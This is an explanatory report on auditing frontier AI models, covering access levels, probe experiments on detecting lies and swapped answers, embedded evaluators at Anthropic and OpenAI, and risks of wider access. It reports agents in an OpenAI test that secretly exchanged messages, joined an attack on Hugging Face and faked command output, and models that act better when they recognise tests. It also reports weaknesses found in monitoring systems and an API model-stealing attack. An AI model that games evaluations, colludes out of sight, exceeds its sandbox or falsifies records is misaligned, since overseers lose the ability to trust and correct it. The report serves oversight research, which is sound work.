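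*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested auditing methods on models trained to keep a secret. Information from the activations helped an auditor in most settings, but prefilling was more effective when the two were compared directly.

### What access, queries and computing power can buy

Goyal and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements so far. Debates about audits tend to concentrate on access, but an auditor can also send more queries or use more computing power. Their experiments vary all three, with a probe standing in for the auditor:

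1. The researchers choose a question to which they know the answer, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. They give the probe a fixed amount of each resource. Access starts with the model's output, then adds the scores or probabilities behind it, and then the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, beginning with the one nearest the output. Data means the number of queries or transcripts. Computing power means the size of the probe.
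3. They train the probe on some examples and test it on others.
4. They repeat this for every combination of resources, 64 times each.

If two combinations give equally good results, an auditor can trade one resource for another. A company that won't show its model's activations might allow more queries instead.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate the difference between the rates at which a model says yes to two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this, each with only five inputs, one of which was the person's group. They measured the probe's accuracy by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated and true gaps over N estimates:

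MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated gap − true gap|

If the true gaps are 0.20 and 0.10 and the probe estimates 0.23 and 0.05, its absolute errors are 0.03 and 0.05, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.04.

More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. If a model's output is yes for half of each group, an auditor who compares the two rates has a standard error of 0.50 with two queries per group and 0.10 with 50. Seeing the hidden layers doesn't enlarge the sample. New York's bias audits make a similar comparison, so an auditor there would probably gain more from complete records of a hiring tool's decisions than from its weights.

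Equal outcomes on a test don't rule out bias that the test didn't trigger. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed a language model's activations directly and observed how its predictions changed. This often revealed substantial bias where a black-box test had shown little. A different black-box test confirmed the finding, which suggests that a better choice of inputs could also have exposed the bias.

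**Detecting manipulated answers.** Suppose an auditor asks how a hiring model rates one applicant, and the company secretly reports the model's answer for another. The test measured how well the probe detected such swaps in another 1,500 small models. It used AUROC, another name for the AUC in the sepsis studies, where 0.50 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

When the probe had access only to the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so retains the most information about whose application the model actually processed.

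Access was decisive in this task, but even with these gains the average was only about 0.69. That average includes probes that learned from a single query per model and did little better than guessing.

The result also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In the main experiment, it chose a substitute whose raw score was about as far from the decision boundary as the real applicant's. When it chose the most similar applicant with the opposite answer instead, the raw score alone exposed the swap almost perfectly. Other black-box audits could do better than 0.50, because this probe judged each answer by itself. A human auditor might notice conflicting answers about two nearly identical applicants. A cryptographic proof tied to the exact input could also expose a swap.

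**Detecting lies.** For this task, the researchers used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a fact it normally got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe.

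| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of these and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 for a probe given 3,000 transcripts without that access, even when the second probe also had the word probabilities. With both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score reached 0.98, so the deeper layers could add little. Making the probe 25 times larger never raised the score by more than 0.035.

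With 3,000 transcripts, a small probe using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model where extra transcripts could make up for the lack of access to the hidden layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tested the probes on new kinds, such as a model denying knowledge of a dangerous subject to a user who states a harmful purpose, or describing itself falsely. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models deliberately picked a wrong answer for a user with harmful intentions, the AUROC was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing.

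With full access, more data slightly lowered the average on new lies, from 0.70 after 100 transcripts to 0.67 after 3,000, probably because the probe learned details of the original lies that didn't apply elsewhere. It may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. More access had a less consistent effect. Full access beat the reply text alone in all eight combinations of model and new lie type with results for both, but it did worse than word probabilities on the deliberately wrong answers.

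An auditor looking for an unknown problem can expect a result closer to the 0.67 than to the 0.99, because she can't train a probe on lies that nobody has found yet.

All the figures are lower bounds, since a better probe might get more out of the same resources. A black-box lie detector, for example, might score higher than the 0.86 found for reply text. The fairness and manipulation results come from very small models and may not hold for large ones. The deepest access tested was to activations, so the experiments don't measure the value of fine-tuning or of the training data. Within those limits, the results support Goyal and colleagues' recommendation that rules should set access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose.

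### Models that recognise tests

More queries can't correct for a model that behaves better during testing. Suppose a model breaks a rule 24% of the time in ordinary use but 13% of the time when a prompt looks like a test. Another 3,000 such prompts would only measure the 13% more precisely.

Researchers call this ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper by Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box tests for deception increasingly unreliable. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested from o3's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard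 black-box access doesn't allow researchers to edit a model's reasoning in this way.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not enough. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

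Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get a model's raw reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses the model's awareness of being tested during its own tests, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it says evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that evaluators don't need it.

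Apollo would itself benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment strongly supports its main point. Evaluators could also build more realistic tests, though without some view of the model's reasoning they would struggle to tell whether it had recognised them as tests. Apollo's confidence in the internal measurements is less well supported. The probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, and the AuditBench models reported faults they didn't have when researchers changed their activations. Some of the 6.5% may likewise be false alarms, and suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may make it behave worse than it would in real use. Evaluators need to check these tools on models whose behaviour they already know, which takes more time than many evaluators get.

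### Three levels of access

Labels such as "white-box" can be misunderstood, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; copies from different points in training; a version without safety training; raw reasoning; a switch to turn off input and output filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, raw scores and gradients (which show how small changes affect the result); fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
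| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmless and dangerous uses; the document setting out intended behaviour; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and kept it safe |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public details of connections to tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
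| Developer's own tests | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; results on how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of them; the design and measured performance of filters | Nothing | Thresholds at which filters act; safety training data, including attack prompts; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
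| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and that they had only public information about what companies currently allow.

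AL1 already requires more time than developers usually allow. AL2 seems achievable, because companies have at various times offered most of what it includes, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the British and American government institutes details of their filters. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think a developer could allow such methods through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

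Nobody has tested whether auditors at AL3 find more than auditors at AL1, but the experiments suggest what each level would make possible. The successful method in the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on one correct answer, needs only AL2. Access to the hidden layer that made the largest difference to lie detection requires AL3. AuditBench's best tools could work at AL1 if the interface let auditors send raw text and write the start of a reply.

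A developer doesn't have to offer the same level of access in every row. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to word probabilities could partly make up for a short test. But full reports and transcripts are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that documents can replace access to the model, since a backdoor may be very hard to find from the outside even with the entire training dataset.

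## What do evaluators inside AI companies see, and what may they publish?

An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still not know how its developer uses the model. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators look at this internal use. These evaluators see far more than other outsiders, but they can't publish everything they see.

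### What tests of a finished model miss

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against judging a whole company from a test of one part of it, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Harm can also come from a model that no customer uses, from weak security, or from how a company makes decisions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made a similar case in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

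A project that Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November 2026 makes the difference concrete. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the four claims it will examine:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
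4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Someone with only the finished model could test the second claim. Testing the first requires training records, testing the third requires logs of internal use, and testing the fourth requires access to the model's raw reasoning and the systems that monitor it.

Some weaknesses are in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour, rather than in the model itself. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Customers could not have found these flaws because they never interact with the monitors.

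The clearest example is the main model in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype for internal use that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders could have tested every OpenAI product on sale without encountering it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

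This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
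- whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add.

METR had published a list of questions for such investigations a day earlier. The first six questions in the agreement roughly match items on that list, but the agreement left out three other items: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

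Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI also restricted the dates, asking for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators give 26 June as the official start, though almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later. They could not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report therefore covers how the agents behaved during one week, and readers can't judge from it whether OpenAI should have prevented the breach.

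OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke with them in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't query the main model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. As a result, the investigators couldn't rerun an agent with a different instruction to find out what would have stopped it.

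The original plan allowed two days. On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time with a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. They didn't learn until that last visit that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was the name of an agent and not a stage of the agents' plan. If they had published after two days, they would probably have misdescribed who was organising much of the work.

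Six days was still short for that amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, the whole set held 6.5 billion. An AI model would have needed almost three hours to read everything once at the 40 million tokens per minute that OpenAI first allowed. By the last visit OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million, which cuts the time to 16 minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits on this work. They say the AI agents they relied on had much worse judgment than human researchers, and that the investigators themselves struggled to check the results by hand. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records, because the agents in those transcripts had been experimenting with ways to fake the output of their own commands.

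OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say any other important removals are noted in the report. Readers can therefore follow the argument in detail, but have to trust the paraphrases.

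One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, gets. The comparison is fair on scope, since crash investigators don't need the airline to agree to their questions. But OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone, and the investigators think its openness with data set a good precedent.

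### Pledges and conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters reported. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators employee-level access. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

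Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The AI company doesn't own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
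3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on their funding if they reach them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

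Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from better terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no such obvious interest.

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested because the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, one idea was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Watching the evaluators would make the candid conversations in the fifth condition difficult. The bar on working at two companies would protect secrets but have serious drawbacks, because few people have the necessary skills, and someone who has seen inside two companies is best placed to notice that one of them is careless.

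On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and a place to work. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the team's tools are roughly those that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside the largest banks. This makes the arrangement sound slightly more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

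OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a sale would have been hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition.

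The table compares the terms. Anthropic has two columns because METR had already done most of an earlier project there when the October arrangement began.

| | Anthropic: METR's research assessment | Anthropic: METR team from October | OpenAI: November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
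| Systems seen | Internal test scores, computing and staffing data; no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Duration and staff | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Six staff, from October 2026 | Apollo: six staff for four months |
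| Payment | None, but free tokens | METR's policy is to take none for independent assessments | The same policy applies to METR |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data and model architecture | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Veto | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it | None; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo: OpenAI can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable |

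Apollo has also agreed not to publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one employee. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they reveal something the records don't contain, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears it. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator also have a reason to say less. Agreeing on a written list of permitted subjects beforehand would remove some of that doubt.

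As written, Anthropic's October terms come closer to the Forum's conditions. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements and thinks all four organisations are good choices, but concludes that access for selected organisations falls short of what Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. No major public report had come out under either company's new terms by early December, so outsiders don't yet know how the terms work in practice.

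### What METR found at Anthropic, and what readers can check

The best test so far is the earlier project, in which METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

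METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

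METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old pace, and without it the company would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic let METR publish these main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR replaced the missing evidence with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

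Outsiders can check some of these claims more fully than others. Anyone can test Anthropic's released models and calculate how fast their scores rose. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to argue, but outsiders can only see those models' scores in METR's chart and can't rerun the tests.

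The 80% figure is much harder to check. METR based it on internal data and interviews, and offered it as a substantially uncertain guess. The claim about bottlenecks is probably the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

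Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help competitors speed up theirs. The Hugging Face investigators worked under a similarly broad redaction clause but had much less redacted, probably because the agents' messages were less useful to a rival. If so, redactions will tend to be heaviest on how quickly AI companies are improving their models, the subject that most worries many people.

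Through embedded access, METR still learned something that the public could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

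METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. The first review, on 20 October, covered misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The second, in November, covered automated research, for which Anthropic has an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

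### Independence, numbers and invitations

Critics of embedded evaluation can cite METR's admissions. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that METR needs strong working relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

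METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several companies, contains a similar admission. The need for good relations influenced the pilot's design, which included a "silent exit option" that let a company leave without publicity. Readers therefore can't assume that the report covers every company that started. METR also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without noting each cut, because it judged that they did not matter enough to its conclusions, and readers can't check that judgment.

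METR has two good replies. First, it doesn't take payment from the companies for this work, so a company can't threaten its budget by cancelling a contract. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Second, it has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the 11-week assessment.

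This is evidence against the idea that evaluators have to flatter the companies they evaluate. But it comes from one company over a few months, and it only covers criticism that METR chose to publish. Readers can't tell whether a criticism was softened before publication. The investigators' footnote suggests that some softening happens, probably in tone and emphasis more than in the findings.

The teams are also small. Two and a half full-time staff had to assess the research of a whole company, and three people had to make sense of 1,300 enormous transcripts. A small team can answer a well-defined question, but it can't also look for problems that nobody thought to ask about, which is one of the main reasons for being inside. The Forum's second condition, several organisations per company, would help with this and with repeatability. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman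 of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded evaluator's work is hard to repeat, because a second team would need the same access and the company may have changed its systems. If two teams examined the same internal evidence separately, readers would at least know whether experts agreed on what it meant. Where most of the evidence is secret and ambiguous, as at Anthropic, a second opinion is probably worth more than a longer report from the first team.

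Evaluators get access only by invitation, and this is the hardest problem for them to solve. Donations free METR from relying on AI companies for salaries, but it still relies on them for access. Anthropic gave up its veto voluntarily, and the public can't hold it to that if the terms change. The Forum's fourth condition is that companies not retaliate, but it would be hard to prove that a company had ended an arrangement because of a critical report. Several proposals include a legal duty to admit evaluators, which would change this more than any contract.

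Evaluators can make it more awkward for a company to hide things by reviewing what it redacts. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It compared the original with the public version and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but somebody outside the company had seen them and could comment on whether the cuts were reasonable.

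### Stating how much an audit supports

Two reports can both say "low risk" when one evaluator has read a company's summary and another has spent months with its records. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are meant to make the difference visible:

- AAL-1, where the auditor still relies heavily on the company, mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
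- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and considers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aren't feasible yet, demand progressively stronger evidence.

By these descriptions, the Hugging Face investigation was probably closer to AAL-1. The investigators checked some of what they received, for instance by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts they came from. But OpenAI chose the datasets and the questions, and several statements in the report are based only on what OpenAI told the investigators. METR's assessment of Anthropic had more of the access that AAL-2 calls for, though it covered only one question about the company. METR's new team at Anthropic could get further, since it may look at incidents and safety practices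 as well as models.

A level describes how much the auditor has verified, not how much the reader can verify. An auditor could reach AAL-2 and then have most of the evidence redacted. The level would be more useful if it came with a statement of how much was published, like the redaction summaries that METR now puts at the top of its reports. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending the full, unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They would add a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, which would give readers who can't examine the evidence some protection against a careless evaluator.

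Audit findings also go out of date. The paper says they should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, METR's November review judged the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but came out 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

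## What risks does wider access bring, and can they be reduced?

Developers usually cite security as their reason for limiting what outsiders can see. Only some of the dangers they describe have actually happened. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collected examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security experts. Google supported the project. Most of the real cases began with customers, employees, contractors or suppliers, and only one with access for outside researchers.

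### Copying a model through its API

A rival can copy much of what a model does with only black-box access. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The technique is well established, but it is hard to prove who has used it. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through automated queries. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in.

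An evaluator could do the same, but most tests use far fewer queries than a large customer sends. The pharmacist's 3,000 questions would make a poor training set. Raw reasoning is more useful to someone copying a model, because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Evaluators who look for deception also need that reasoning, so developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing it.

An attacker may also recover part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary API access to extract the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. The final layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extract the rest. Theft of a whole leading model through an API has not been documented.

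The attack relied on the detailed word probabilities that some APIs returned, and on a setting that let users adjust them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that such defences also remove useful functions.

Output probabilities are one of the cheapest ways to notice that a provider has changed a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" several times, asked for one token back and compared the average probabilities with earlier ones. They tested this on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. The method distinguished altered copies from originals with an AUC of 0.92, against 0.67 for Model Equality Testing, which compares only the replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year instead of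 $146.

But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Some providers may never have offered them, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to security.

Researchers have also lost access to the probabilities a model assigns to text they supply. In 2023, before the layer-stealing attack, OpenAI stopped customers from combining two settings that together had revealed these probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed them to measure how far an agent's choices depended on material that should not have influenced those choices. The closed APIs did not provide them, so the researchers ran a weaker yes-or-no test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other closed services they tried returned nothing usable. A developer could avoid much of this loss by returning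 full probabilities only to approved testers.

### Stolen weights and leaked secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its filters, and the developer can't revoke their access. The risk is greatest when copies leave the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting offers little protection if every recipient holds a copy, because a single leak can make the weights public. Hurel and colleagues give no example of an evaluator stealing the weights of a closed model.

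Trade secrets include training methods, the choice of data and the design of data centres. The known leaks of these secrets came from people working for the companies. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the hardware and software behind the company's AI data centres. A contractor left an unprotected folder online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Even a model's size can be sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

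Protecting trade secrets only partly overlaps with protecting the public, though companies often present the first as the second. Anyone can misuse a dangerous model if its weights leak, whereas a leaked training method costs the company an advantage and puts the public at risk only if somebody dangerous can afford to use it. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, which mixes commercial and safety concerns. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should be able to explain who could do harm with the information, and how.

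Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees the questions can train on them, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, readers can't fully trust their independence or their results.

Access to training data or user logs can expose personal data. Attackers could also get in through an evaluator's accounts. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen the login tokens of a Salesloft chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce systems, and had used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data. A small evaluation team with access to several AI companies would be a similar target, although no such theft is publicly known.

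### Misuse by users

Misuse is the best documented of these risks, and it takes no special access. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate reconnaissance, password theft and network intrusion. At least 17 organisations may have been affected, including some in healthcare and emergency services. Open models have also been misused. WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, used the open model GPT-J, and its maker said he had fine-tuned it on material about malware.

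Keeping Claude's weights private let Anthropic detect the model's misuse, though it did not prevent it. The developers of GPT-J had no logs of how people used their copies of the model.

### The dispute over open weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, at least at first. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it or make them install a fix, and they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The paper doesn't object to most open releases, and it suggests staged release and special access for researchers as ways to keep many of the benefits of openness.

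In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask how much risk an open model adds to that from closed models and existing tools such as web search. If a library book explains how to make a poison as well as a model does, publishing the model adds little danger. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison well enough to support a conclusion. They thought the added risk was clearer for fake sexual images of real people.

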